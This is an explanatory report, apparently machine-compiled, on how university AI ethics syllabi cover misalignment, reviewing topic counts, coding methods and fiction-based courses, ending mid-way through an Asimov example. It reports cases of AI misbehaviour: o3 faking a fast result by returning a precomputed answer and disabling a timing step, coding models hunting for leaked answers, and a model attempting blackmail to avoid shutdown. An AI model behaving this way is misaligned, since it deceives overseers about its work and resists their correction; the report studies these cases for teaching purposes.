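# What university AI ethics syllabi teach about misalignment and machine agency

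## The question, the terms and what a syllabus can show

University departments of computer science, philosophy, communication and law all teach courses in AI ethics, which covers the moral and social consequences of artificial intelligence. Since about 2019, education researchers have studied these courses through their syllabi, which list each course's topics, readings and aims. The courses commonly cover bias, privacy and automation, but they cover AI systems that pursue the wrong goal much less consistently.

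The research organisation METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model found the answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and switched off a step that the software needed to time the program. The result looked correct and almost infinitely fast, according to METR's post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025).

This case has no obvious place in an AI ethics course's week on bias or privacy. An instructor could mention it after a screening of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, save it for a closing session on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), or set it as a lab exercise. Students would leave those classes with quite different ideas of whether the problem exists.

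### Misalignment, malfunction and misuse

The o3 case is an example of misalignment, in which an AI system's behaviour serves a different objective from the one its designers or users intended. The testers wanted fast code, but they could only measure a score. The score was a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. Clicks are a proxy for a reader's interest, and passed tests are a proxy for working software. A proxy does little harm as long as the only practical way to raise it is to do the thing it stands for, but o3 could raise its score without writing fast code.

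A system can be misaligned in this sense whether or not it can tell what people want. METR contrasts o3 with an older AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The older AI had no general knowledge of how humans meant the game to work, so its odd play could be attributed to a lack of ability, but that explanation is harder to apply to o3. When asked afterwards whether its plan for the graphics program adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten, though on some other tasks it reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted.

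Newer models still behave this way. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models hard problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak, and nearly every model searched for the answer anyway. Gui attributes this to a shortcut the models learned during training, in environments where answers did leak. If Gui is right, this is goal-directed misbehaviour, meaning harmful or unwanted conduct best explained by what a system is optimising for rather than by a breakdown or human misuse. The term does not imply that the system has desires or consciousness.

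A malfunction differs from misalignment in its cause. If a delivery robot hits a kerb because its camera has failed, a new camera solves the problem. When o3 faked its speed, its program ran as written, and a model more skilled at raising scores might have hidden the trick better. In misuse, the harmful aim belongs to a person. A chatbot that writes a convincing scam letter for a fraudster is doing what its user asked, but nobody at METR asked o3 to fake its speed.

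Published taxonomies group these risks differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks), lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks as separate areas. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader heading, "malfunctions", which covers both unreliable performance and a possible loss of control over AI, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. In a syllabus that borrows this term, "malfunctions" could therefore refer to a broken sensor, a misaligned agent or both.

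It takes judgement to decide what a system's behaviour is "best explained by", and even a full record of the behaviour may not provide enough evidence to decide. METR left one task out of its list of reward hacking examples for this reason. The instructions allowed only a small set of programming operations. The models often used forbidden ones, and the testers could not tell whether this was a learned strategy or the models had forgotten the instructions.

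### Five ways a course can treat the subject

A course can omit misalignment, present it as fiction or as speculation about the future, teach it under another name, or teach it as a current technical problem. Each treatment would appear differently in a syllabus.

| Treatment | Evidence that would place a course there |
|---|---|
| Left out | A full schedule and reading list with nothing, under any name, about systems that pursue an unintended objective |
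| Fiction | Films or stories as the only material on the subject, or a session that treats the idea as a myth or a film cliché |
| Speculation about the future | Headings such as "superintelligence" or "the singularity" (a hypothetical point of runaway technological change), with readings only about systems that do not yet exist |
| Another name | Sessions on bias, recommendation algorithms or metrics whose readings trace a harm to a proxy objective but do not connect it with misalignment |
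| Present technical problem | Readings that document the behaviour in existing systems, or exercises in which students produce, measure or reduce it |

The scale describes how a course presents the subject, not how good the course is. A philosophy instructor may have good reasons to spend a seminar on hypothetical machines. A single course might also combine treatments, such as a film in week two and an experiment in week nine. Both entries would then apply, and averaging them would hide the difference between them.

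A course that assigns fiction may be using it to teach a real problem, or it may be presenting the problem itself as fictional. *Experience Report* (Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a textbook and instructor materials that use science fiction to teach computing ethics to undergraduates. A short story in such a course can introduce a real problem, but it is evidence of a technical treatment only when the session pairs it with technical material, such as a paper on reward hacking.

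The entry for "another name" is the easiest to miss. If a class reads about a news feed that promotes outrage because it ranks posts by expected clicks, the students have studied a proxy objective and the damage it did. But if the session is titled "Social media and democracy" and nobody uses the word "misalignment", someone searching for that word would put the course under "left out".

The opposite error is also possible. *AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) reports "value misalignment" in some syllabi and groups it with misinformation and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a chatbot) as a concern about generative AI. That grouping suggests the term refers to a present-day problem. But a topic list with no accompanying reading or assignment could equally describe a lab session or ten minutes of speculation, so this interpretation is provisional.

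### Where the syllabi come from

Syllabus analysis categorizes and counts the topics, readings and aims in a large set of syllabi. For AI ethics, much of that set comes from a single source.

In November 2017 the mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote in *The New York Times* that academics were "asleep at the wheel" on technology ethics. Instructors who already taught the subject objected, and Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, began collecting their courses in a spreadsheet that anyone could add to. Boing Boing's *More than 50 tech ethics courses, with links to syllabi* (2017) counted 57 courses on 20 November, six days after the essay. By January 2021 the list had 259 entries.

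Javed, Nasir and colleagues (2022) screened those 259 courses for *Get out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education*. They removed courses that had no public syllabus, had a syllabus in a language other than English or were unrelated to AI, which left 123. They added 43 more through targeted searches for courses in under-represented regions, but 116 of the final 166 were still North American.

The skew comes from how the list grew. To be included, an instructor had to hear about the list, probably through social media, and be willing to post course materials publicly. Many universities keep syllabi behind a login, so willing instructors may have had nothing to link to. Javed and colleagues also suspect that law teachers stayed away because they did not think of their subject as ethics. Instructors who taught AI safety in computer science departments and saw it as engineering may have stayed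 away for the same reason. If so, the list undercounts the courses most likely to treat misalignment as a technical problem. No study has measured how many such courses are missing.

Several studies draw on this list. *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, 2019) analysed 115 syllabi from it. *More Than "If Time Allows"* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) reused the AI courses among them and added courses from a systematic collection at 20 leading US computer science programmes. These studies and Javed's counted some of the same courses, so any agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it would be from independent samples.

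Other researchers have collected syllabi without using the list. Hooper (2026), in *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, searched the first ten pages of Google results for three phrases and found only 24 usable syllabi from 2023 to 2025. Mittal and colleagues checked each of India's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions and gathered 3,395 computing syllabi. Their method does not depend on instructors volunteering syllabi, but it can only include published ones, and fewer than half of the institutions had put their curricula online.

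### How researchers sort the topics

Most studies code syllabi by hand. Garrett and colleagues studied 51 courses, of which 31 were standalone AI ethics courses (courses whose main aims are ethical) and 20 were technical courses with some ethics content. Two researchers listed every topic they found in the schedules, reading lists and course descriptions. They first labelled the topics without fixed categories, which is called open coding, and then grouped related labels into clusters. They used the clusters to write a codebook, a set of definitions for deciding which topics belong in each category. They then applied the codebook to every syllabus, discussed doubtful cases until they agreed, and tallied the results.

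The resulting topic categories overlap. Facial recognition might appear under privacy, bias or law, depending on how the instructor arranged the course, and the researchers warn against reading their percentages as a strong signal of importance. More important for this report, they did not describe any additional category that appeared in fewer than five syllabi. Misalignment could therefore have been a distinct topic in four of the 31 standalone courses, about one in eight, without appearing in the published results.

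A codebook can also determine in advance whether a topic counts as present or future. Hooper adopted four categories from an earlier framework. One of them, "Beyond the Horizons", covers hypothetical scenarios, and its signal words include "singularity" and "AGI". A coder who follows that rule would count a session on AGI safety as future even if all its readings were experiments on existing models. The count would then reflect the codebook's choice of signal words as much as the instructor's decision. One researcher did the coding and a second scholar checked it, with agreement of at least 70%, but this kind of check only tests whether the coding follows the rules. The rules may still be unsuitable for a different question.

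Javed and colleagues let software find the groups instead. Their method, Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), is a topic model: a statistical procedure that looks for words that tend to occur together. It treats each syllabus as a mixture of hidden topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities attached. For a word *w* and a syllabus *d*, summing over the topics *k*,

P(*w* | *d*) = Σₖ P(*w* | *k*) × P(*k* | *d*)

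The chance that a word in a given syllabus is "robot" depends on how much of the syllabus each topic takes up and how common "robot" is within that topic. The software uses only the words in the syllabi to find the two sets of probabilities on the right-hand side that best account for them.

Topic modelling still involves human decisions. The researchers removed common words, reduced the rest to their dictionary forms, and chose ten topics using a measure of how closely the words in each topic are related. Two experts then named each topic after inspecting its 15 most probable words and the associated syllabi. Five of the ten topics were about course administration, with words such as "grade", "email" and "plagiarism".

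LDA has a serious weakness as a way to tell whether syllabi treat misalignment as fiction, speculation or a technical problem. It treats a text as a "bag of words", counting the words but ignoring their order, so negation and irony are lost. "Why AI will take over" and "Why AI will not take over" differ by one very common word. The topic that the experts labelled "Philosophy" has "machine", "future" and "robot" among its leading words, and Javed and colleagues could only suggest possible readings: machines that surpass humans, the programming of ethics into machines, or the ethics of using robots in war and eldercare. Only the first is close to misalignment.

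More recently, *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) used a language model in evaluating syllabi against a scoring rubric. A language model can at least recognize negation, but its results still depend on the rubric's criteria.

### What the documents leave out

A syllabus is good evidence that an instructor planned to cover a topic, but much weaker evidence that an unlisted topic never came up. Garrett and colleagues note that a class may discuss ethics even if its syllabus lists no ethics topics, so their data show only that ethics is not an explicit part of such a course. An instructor could likewise have read about the o3 case in the news and discussed it in class the same day without adding it to the syllabus. For some technical courses, the researchers had only brief course descriptions, which support even fewer conclusions.

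An instructor's framing of a reading is even harder to infer from a syllabus. An instructor could assign Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about the dangers of machines that surpass human intelligence, as a warning to take seriously or as an example of hype to criticize, and the syllabus entry would be the same.

Syllabi state what instructors intend to teach, but finding out what students learn requires studying the students. Javed and colleagues found that the stated aims often did not match the teaching methods listed in the same syllabi, and none of the Indian courses that Mittal and colleagues identified as covering AI ethics documented an assessment dedicated to it. Students can even move away from a curriculum's aims. *Towards a More Inclusive Curriculum* (Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which engineering students' concern for public welfare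 declined over the course of their degree.

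## What the syllabus studies counted

Researchers who categorize the topics of AI ethics courses usually find bias, fairness and privacy near the top of their lists. None of the main topic lists published since 2019 has a separate category for misalignment, reward hacking or misspecified objectives. The syllabi do include related material, but it is spread across headings such as "future of AI", "philosophy" and "safety". How much there is is hard to work out from the published numbers, for reasons that differ from study to study.

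### Bias in most courses, the future in a quarter

Fiesler, Garrett and Beard sorted 115 syllabi from across technology ethics into 15 topics and found "AI and algorithms" in 55 courses and "AI and robots" in 27. These topics are too broad to distinguish a class on a biased hiring program from a class on a program that exploits flaws in how it is scored, since both concern algorithms.

Garrett and colleagues looked only at AI ethics courses. They studied 31 standalone courses from 22 US universities and reported eight categories. The numbers of courses in the table were calculated from their percentages.

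| Category | Share of courses | Courses (of 31) | Examples of what the researchers filed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 87% | 27 | Discrimination, fairness, software that predicts reoffending |
| Automation and robots | 71% | 22 | Jobs, autonomous weapons, self-driving cars, robot rights |
| Law and policy | 55% | 17 | Regulation, predictive policing |
| Philosophy and morality | 45% | 14 | Human responsibility, existential threat from AI, morals for AI systems |
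| Consequences of algorithms | 45% | 14 | Filter bubbles, recommender systems, targeted advertising |
| Privacy | 32% | 10 | Data sharing, surveillance of employees |
| Future of AI | 26% | 8 | Superintelligence, the singularity, the future of jobs |
| History of AI | 19% | 6 | The rise of AI, theories of intelligence |

Most of the material under "Automation and robots" concerns topics other than machines that go wrong. Students discussed how self-driving trucks would change the haulage industry, whether robots should have rights, and what a self-driving car should decide in a dangerous situation. The car problem is about which objective people should give a machine. A class can discuss it at length without considering misalignment, in which the car would pursue a different objective from the one its makers intended.

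Material on machines with the wrong goal is more likely to be in three other rows. Garrett and colleagues filed superintelligence under "future of AI", along with a public quarrel in which Elon Musk wanted to regulate AI in advance and Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears harmful. They put the existential threat from AI under philosophy and morality, and recommender systems, which may maximize clicks at the expense of what readers want, under "consequences of algorithms". They give no separate figures for these topics. Because a course can be in several rows, the 36 entries in these three could cover all 31 courses or fewer than half of them, and many of the entries probably had nothing to do with a machine's goals.

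The researchers kept a "future" category partly because instructors used the word so often in topic descriptions, frequently with no further detail. (Hooper's 2026 study, by contrast, started with a ready-made category for hypothetical scenarios.) So there is reasonable evidence that about a quarter of these courses set aside time for the future of AI. Some of that time went to jobs, and the label doesn't show what students were taught about the AI of the day.

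Garrett and colleagues also looked for gaps by comparing their categories with a taxonomy of AI ethics guidelines. They found accessibility for disabled people in only one course, nothing specific on diversity in the AI workforce, and almost nothing on sustainability, which the guidelines also neglected. They did not name misaligned systems as a gap, perhaps because they had seen the subject in enough syllabi or because they had not thought to look for it.

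### Ethics inside technical courses

A student can complete an AI degree in the United States without taking a course on AI ethics. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026) used software to collect degree requirements from 569 institutions, which produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates. By April 2026 the researchers had found 73 AI majors, up from 62 at the end of January, and could analyse the requirements of 66. Of these, 25 (37.9%) required a course in responsible or ethical AI, as did 21 of 87 AI minors (24.1%). Of the majors, 77% required machine learning.

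These figures show which courses are required, not what they teach. Muzny and colleagues sorted courses into 13 types, including one for responsible or ethical AI but none for AI safety, so a required safety course could have been counted under ethics or "miscellaneous AI". In the other 41 majors, students who do not choose an ethics elective depend on whatever their technical courses or a general computing ethics course covers.

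In 2019, Jeffrey Saltz and colleagues published a review of 186 courses in AI, machine learning and data science at leading US programmes. Saltz's team found some mention of ethics in only 36 of them, according to Garrett and colleagues. Among the technical courses the share was just 12%, even though the team tended to include doubtful cases.

Garrett and colleagues looked more closely at 20 technical courses that did mention ethics. Bias, fairness and privacy were by far the most common topics. Three courses taught differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what a model can reveal about the people in its training data. Most instructors left ethics to the last two classes. One raised it on the first day, and another planned to discuss it only "if time allows", a phrase the paper took for its title.

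This way of selecting courses can miss those that teach misalignment. Saltz and colleagues looked for ethics-related topics such as privacy, fairness and bias. An instructor in reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding some of its actions) might give a lecture on rewards that produce the wrong behaviour and list it as "reward design". That would be a technical treatment of misalignment, but a researcher looking for ethics might well pass over it. The 12% is therefore a poor guide to how many technical courses taught misalignment.

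Mittal and colleagues searched more widely in India and found substantive AI ethics content in 75 of 3,395 computing syllabi, or 2.2%. Three in five of these courses gave it one session, one in five gave it two, and only 7%, about five courses, were about AI ethics throughout. Where a course title or description did not mention ethics, the researchers checked the learning outcomes for related themes, including the safety implications of intelligent technologies. They were therefore better able than Saltz's team to notice a safety lecture in a technical course, if the stated outcomes reflected it.

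Mittal and colleagues found some material related to misalignment. Their category "AI safety and robustness" covers 12 of the 75 courses (16%). Most of it concerns reliability, secure behaviour and resistance to adversarial inputs (inputs designed to fool a model), so it belongs with malfunction and misuse. But the category also includes safe reinforcement learning, which is closer to misalignment because it deals with systems that learn from rewards. The phrase "value misalignment" appears in a different category, for concerns about generative AI, which covers eight courses. The paper gives no separate figure for value misalignment.

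Even if the two categories shared no courses and all 20 courses taught misalignment, they would make up 0.6% of the syllabi. The true share could be higher only if other instructors taught the subject and the researchers recorded it under neither heading. That is possible, since many syllabi are brief, but many lectures would have to have gone unrecorded to raise the share much at these institutions.

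In their background section, Mittal and colleagues cite a safety test in which a language model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They use the example to show why students need AI ethics, but it seems to be a case of goal-directed misbehaviour, which doesn't clearly fit any topic in their table.

### What software found in the syllabi

Javed and colleagues applied a topic model to their 166 courses. It produced five groups of words about course content, labelled "Media & society", "Philosophy", "Responsibility", "Data security" and "Applications". "Media & society" was the most prevalent. The words "alignment", "objective", "reward" and "safety" are not among the ten leading words listed for each group.

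The "Philosophy" group, which includes robots and the future, comes closest to covering misalignment and machine agency. Syllabi in this group often include films and novels alongside ethical theories such as utilitarianism. This is weak evidence that students encounter misaligned machines mainly in fiction, because a course could cover robots and novels in different weeks.

The group of words about robots and the future made up 31% of the content in courses that several departments taught together, compared with 19% in computer science and 18% in the humanities. These percentages exclude words about course administration. Computer science courses gave the most weight to the "Responsibility" group, which included words such as "build", "decision" and "explain". So words about robots and the future were not especially common in the departments that would be most likely to teach misalignment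 as engineering.

The missing words are weak evidence. The software did not find ethics as a separate topic either, even though every course in the collection was an ethics course, because a word common to every syllabus doesn't distinguish one group from another. With only five content groups for all 166 syllabi, a subject that fills one week in a handful of courses also contributes too few words to form its own group.

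Hooper and Lunn (2024), in *Exploring AI Ethics Syllabi Through NLP Cluster Analysis*, ended up with still fewer groups. They took 45 syllabi and converted the topic lists into strings of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings lay close together. They then had software divide the syllabi into clusters, trying every number of clusters from two to ten. One of their tests was the silhouette score. For each syllabus, it compares the average distance *a* to the others in its own cluster with the average distance *b* to those in the nearest other cluster:

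*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A score near 1 means a syllabus is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and a score near 0 means it lies on the border between clusters. Two clusters worked best on this and the other tests. One was general and philosophical, and the other contained technical topics and specific ethical concepts. Misalignment could fall in either cluster, since superintelligence would fit the philosophical one and reward hacking the technical one.

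Hooper and Lunn also compared syllabi from before 2023 with later ones to see whether the release of ChatGPT had made a difference, and they report that the topics changed. Across the whole set, however, the syllabi converged on data, bias, privacy and fairness. These results don't suggest that chatbots had made misaligned systems a standard subject by then.

A syllabus study can miss a subject because its rubric leaves it out. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score 24 syllabi from 16 US institutions on 20 criteria. The model played four roles in turn, including a course instructor and a department chair. The criteria include bias mitigation, accessibility, the variety of readings and whether the syllabus states if the instructor has tenure. One criterion concerns topics with the potential for harm, but its examples are demographic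 parity and equal opportunity, which are measures of fairness between groups. A course on reward hacking could earn points there only if the criterion were interpreted broadly.

The sample also leaned towards fairness because the researchers searched for phrases such as "fairness in AI course syllabus". Unsurprisingly, fairness was the most common focus among the graduate courses, at 10 of 18. The researchers checked the model's theme counts by hand, which was a sensible precaution because its output included syllabi that were not in the set when they prompted it for simple statistics.

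### What instructors publish about their teaching

Two literature reviews examined published papers about the courses. One of them, *AI ethics education* (Wiese, Patil and colleagues, 2025), narrowed 2,668 records to 25 papers from 2018 to early 2023. The papers cover schools and public workshops as well as universities. Their most frequent ethics topic was risk, ahead of bias and privacy.

Wiese and colleagues describe risk as a catch-all, so its count is limited evidence that instructors were teaching about dangerous systems, even though it looks like stronger evidence than any other count. Some papers said only that students should know AI can have negative consequences. In others, the risk was to privacy, or came from biased algorithms, misinformation or autonomous robots. The reviewers' list of ethics topics includes "autonomy", "deception" and "robotics" as well as "risk or safety",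 but has no topic for systems with the wrong objective. The reviewers would probably have counted a paper on misalignment under risk, so readers couldn't tell it from a paper on data leaks in the results.

In their 2026 review, *AI ethics education*, Hillis, Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for papers on higher education up to the summer of 2024. They began with 50,766 records and kept 43 papers. Of these, 27 dealt with bias and fairness, 15 with privacy and surveillance, nine with security and safety, and two with trust and human oversight. Misaligned systems would fit best in the last two categories, but the reviewers explain "security and safety" as risk mitigation and harm prevention, which would cover a hacked database equally well.

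Hillis and colleagues suggest that bias and fairness dominate partly because instructors have more case studies and teaching materials for them. If they are right, misalignment may have been rare because there was less material for teaching it, whatever instructors thought of its importance. A less charitable explanation is that instructors dismissed the subject as science fiction. The review doesn't show which explanation is right, because it counted the topics the papers covered, not their authors' reasons for choosing them.

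Both reviews are also limited as evidence about ordinary courses, because most teaching never leads to a publication. An instructor who has given the same lecture on badly chosen objectives for ten years, for example, has little reason to write a paper about it. Wiese and colleagues note that published accounts may favour novel methods.

### How a topic can be taught and not counted

Garrett and colleagues used a cut-off of five syllabi, so their results could omit a topic that appeared in four of their 31 standalone courses. Fiesler and colleagues also set a minimum, ten of 115 syllabi, which would have excluded a topic that appeared in nine technology ethics courses (7.8%).

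Those are the limits within the samples. For AI ethics courses in general the uncertainty is greater, because a small sample can easily contain fewer examples of something than its true share would suggest. Suppose that a fifth of all AI ethics courses had a session on misalignment, and that researchers drew 31 courses at random. If *X* is the number of courses in the sample with such a session, the probability of finding four or fewer is

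P(*X* ≤ 4) = Σₖ C(31, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8³¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.23

with *k* running from 0 to 4, and C(31, *k*) standing for the number of ways to choose *k* courses out of 31. A topic in one course out of five would thus miss the threshold almost a quarter of the time. If the true share were 30%, the probability would fall to about 2%.

If the coders would have given misalignment its own category, its absence from the table is fairly strong evidence that it was not a routine topic in AI ethics courses at the time. But it is very little evidence that fewer than one course in eight, or even one in five, taught it. These probabilities are only a rough guide, because the real sample was not random and over-represented instructors who were active on social media.

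The coders may well not have given misalignment its own category. When researchers group related labels, they tend to merge small topics into larger ones before applying a threshold. A class on superintelligent machines with the wrong goals counts towards "future of AI", and a class on news feeds optimized for clicks counts towards "consequences of algorithms". Both classes are in the totals, but nobody can identify them there, and lowering the threshold from five courses to one would not have changed that.

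The 20 technical courses are a partial exception, because Garrett and colleagues mentioned some topics that they found only once there, such as harassment, sustainability and the ethics of data collection. They may not have listed every such topic. Most of the syllabi also named their topics without explaining them, so a heading such as "ethics" could have included a lecture on misaligned systems.

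Searching the studies for the word "misalignment" can also produce false matches. In a shorter version of their paper, Javed and colleagues report numerous "misalignments" in the courses, but they mean mismatches between aims and teaching methods.

Hillis and colleagues searched for papers that combined education, ethics and AI, and the other researchers mostly started with lists of ethics courses or searches for them. Most of these studies could therefore miss an AI safety course whose instructor never used the word "ethics", no matter how much of it dealt with misalignment.

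Finally, most of the evidence is old for a field that changes this fast. The hand counts of US courses used syllabi from before 2020, and Javed and colleagues took their main list in January 2021. Mittal and colleagues collected the syllabi as they stood in June 2025. METR published its account of o3's faked speed that same year, so a class built around it in the autumn term would have been too late for that count and both literature reviews.

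## Misalignment as speculation and as fiction

A course can treat misbehaving machines as a matter for the distant future, and it can teach about them through fiction. The two often go together because many films about AI are set in the future. But a seminar on superintelligence may use no fiction, and a short story can describe a fault that software has today. An instructor who discusses only future machines gives students little reason to think the problem already exists.

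### Why a course might give superintelligence little time

Tuovinen and Rohunen (2021), in *Teaching AI Ethics to Engineering Students*, describe an optional eight-week course that they taught online at the University of Oulu in Finland. They wanted engineering students to practise ethical argument as well as learn about AI systems, so topics could lie anywhere between philosophy and technology. They also wanted to offer both guidance for immediate use and ideas that would outlast the current technology, so topics could lie anywhere between practice and theory. Crossing these two axes gives four categories:

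- Timeless Foundations (philosophy and theory): established ethical concepts, theories and traditions
- Practical Guidance (philosophy and practice): ethical principles and guidelines for AI
- Here and Now (technology and practice): AI applications of the present and near future, with their ethical issues
- Beyond the Horizon (technology and theory): the future potential of AI and the ethics of hypothetical scenarios

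Tuovinen and Rohunen centred the course on the problems of existing applications, which they list as safety, bias, accountability, explainability and privacy. They gave the least attention to the most abstract and futuristic topics, such as metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean) and superintelligence. They think a course should include some visions of the future, and they don't claim that the dangers of superintelligence are imaginary. But they argue that the further ahead an instructor looks, the less anyone knows about what AI will be able to do, and the less likely today's concrete advice is to help.

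I find no fault with that as a reason to spend little time on superintelligence.

It is a weaker reason to skip reward hacking, since an engineer can already test whether a system is exploiting its reward. The scheme also makes such a topic hard to place because, on the technology side, the theoretical end of the axis stands for the future. Why a learning system exploits a badly chosen reward is a theoretical question, but systems that do this already exist.

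None of the eight weekly themes at Oulu names misalignment, though it could have come up under safety or in the week on AI as a decision-maker. The first lecture opened with the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Tuovinen and Rohunen used it to show safety problems other than misalignment: a malfunction can kill, its cause and the person responsible may be hard to identify, and even a perfect system may have to choose between bad options.

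Seven students later rated the course on a five-point scale, giving it an average of 4.71 for raising their awareness of current ethical issues and 4.43 for raising their awareness of issues that may arise in the future. With seven answers, that gap is a total of two points, so it is very weak evidence about the effect of mostly leaving out superintelligence.

### Nine topics out of 285

Hooper coded 24 recent syllabi using four categories from this Oulu scheme. Fourteen of the syllabi came from outside science and engineering. Hooper counted the topics in course schedules, descriptions and learning objectives, counting each topic once per syllabus. The shares below are based on those counts.

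| Category | Signal words in the codebook | Topics | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless Foundations | Definitions of AI and ethics, ethical theories | 56 | 20% |
| Practical Guidance | Fairness, equity, security, guidelines | 93 | 33% |
| Here and Now | Algorithmic bias, predictive policing, writing with generative AI | 127 | 45% |
| Beyond the Horizon | The singularity, AGI | 9 | 3% |

Only nine of Hooper's 285 topics, about 3%, concerned the far future. This figure isn't comparable with the 26% of courses in which Garrett and colleagues found a "future of AI" topic, because one is a share of topics and the other a share of courses. Hooper doesn't report how many syllabi the nine topics came from, so the share of courses covering the future could be anywhere from 4%, if they all came from one syllabus, to 38%, if each came from a different one. We therefore can't tell from the two studies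 whether interest in the subject rose or fell.

The 3% is also a poor measure of how often instructors taught misalignment. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), teaching material about the CoastRunners boat, is a good test of the codebook. The developers wanted the boat to win races and used points as the proxy objective. The boat instead circled in a lagoon, hitting targets that kept reappearing. It crashed and caught fire, but still scored about 20% more than human players. The case study calls this misalignment and specification gaming, and presents it as a real event.

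If a syllabus listed this case, Hooper's definitions would place it in Here and Now, which covers present AI and excludes purely hypothetical scenarios. But the signal words for that category wouldn't lead a coder there, and the coder might choose a different category based on the title of the class. That could be Beyond the Horizon if the instructor had called the class "AGI safety", or Practical Guidance if it was called "designing good objectives".

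So a coder can record misalignment as a present problem, but the results wouldn't show it separately because it would be counted among the 127 topics in Here and Now. Under Hooper's second set of codes, 112 of those topics had social implications and eight had environmental ones, which leaves between seven and 15 with neither. The codebook excludes technical discussion from "social" if it makes no reference to people, so a purely technical session on reward hacking would probably be among the topics with neither. A session that also considered harm to users would be among the 112.

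Beyond the Horizon contains only nine topics, so coding errors could matter. The reported agreement between the coder and the scholar who checked the work means they disagreed on at most 30% of the topics, or about 85. If they disagreed on that many, moving just nine of them into Beyond the Horizon would double its size. The two discussed and resolved their disagreements, but a reader can't tell how many concerned this category.

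Hooper also drew up a 34-item checklist for instructors, which may influence courses more than the count does. It lists superintelligence, the singularity and existential risk under "Beyond the Horizon". It doesn't name alignment, misspecified objectives or reward hacking, although "ethical risks in real-world deployment" is broad enough to include them. The checklist would therefore prompt an instructor to discuss human extinction as a future possibility, but not specifically to discuss models that cheat on their tests today.

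### Courses built on stories

Instructors who teach with science fiction do not necessarily think AI's dangers are remote. Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei begin *Teaching AI Ethics Using Science Fiction* by insisting that the implications of AI research are "not some far off concern". Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, has taught computer ethics through science fiction since 2013, according to AIhub's *Computing and technology ethics* (2023).

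The course the three developed starts with ethical theories and professional codes. Students then spend several weeks applying each theory to a short story, before moving on to surveillance, social media and self-driving cars. In one story, an app lets people pay strangers for information. Others concern robots that look after parents with dementia. Most of the course is about what people do with technology, so a reading list full of science fiction is not good evidence that a class studied machines with the wrong goals.

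The same is true of the textbook that followed, *Computing and Technology Ethics* (Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2023), which combines an anthology of 12 stories with chapters on ethical frameworks, knowledge, privacy, society and professional conduct. Burton and colleagues (2026) report on teaching with the book at six institutions. At the University of Illinois Chicago, every computer science major has to take the course. At Kentucky, enrolment rose from 45 to 115 as the department introduced an AI certificate that requires an ethics class. The six accounts come closest to misalignment at Carleton University in Canada, where the instructor supplemented the book with material on "unintended consequences".

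These instructors prefer stories to case studies partly because case studies identify the ethical problem for students. In a story, the problem arises while the characters are busy with something else, so students have to notice it themselves, a useful skill for anyone who will have to spot a faked result among genuine ones. Stories also give students some distance from subjects on which they already hold strong opinions, such as war or elections. And since nobody can list all the problems graduates will face in ten years, the instructors want to train imagination more than recall.

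Students mostly liked the approach. Some in Chicago complained that the class was too much like an English class, and others found the reading too hard. At Simmons University in Boston, students wanted a system that would tell them what was right, and were sometimes frustrated when a story seemed to contrive a moral grey area.

Other courses rely on films and television. Philip Walsh, a philosopher at Fordham University, described a course called "AI, Sci-Fi, and Human Values" to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021). Students watched *Ex Machina*, *Her* and *2001* and read a philosophical book on the promise of AI. Walsh describes the concerns of this teaching as epistemic, metaphysical and existential. Students in such a course could discuss a murderous computer mainly as a puzzle about minds, without asking what its designers had told it to do.

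A course can also combine fiction with technical work. In the spring 2020 version of Vanderbilt University's *Schedule* (2017), students read Isaac Asimov's story "Robot Dreams" aloud on the first day. For the next class they read the first page of "The First Law of Robotics: A Call to Arms", a computer science paper named after one of Asimov's rules, and part of an essay by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the ethics of AI. Later, the schedule paired an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* with a session on the technology behind it. The first week's topic was personhood, though, so even this schedule doesn't show that students discussed a badly specified objective.

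### A specification failure from 1942

Asimov's robot stories show how precisely fiction can describe such a failure. Clarke (1993) reads them as thought experiments about the consequences of a design made up of three laws. Asimov first stated the laws formally in a March 1942 story, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*. The First Law says that a robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

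In Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), two engineers, Powell and Donovan, go to a mining station on Mercury. They need selenium to keep their life support running, so Donovan tells a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool. Speedy doesn't come back, and the engineers find it running in a huge circle around the pool and talking nonsense.

Powell eventually works out the cause. An unforeseen danger lies near the pool. Speedy's makers had strengthened the Third Law because the robot was expensive, and Donovan had given the order casually, which weakened the Second Law's pull. Self-protection therefore drives Speedy away when it gets close to the pool, and obedience draws it back once it is further out.

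A simple formula, which is not in the story, reproduces this behaviour. Let the order pull Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength *a*, and let the danger push it away with a strength *b*/*d*, where *d* is the distance from the pool. The two balance when

*a* = *b*/*d*, or *d* = *b*/*a*

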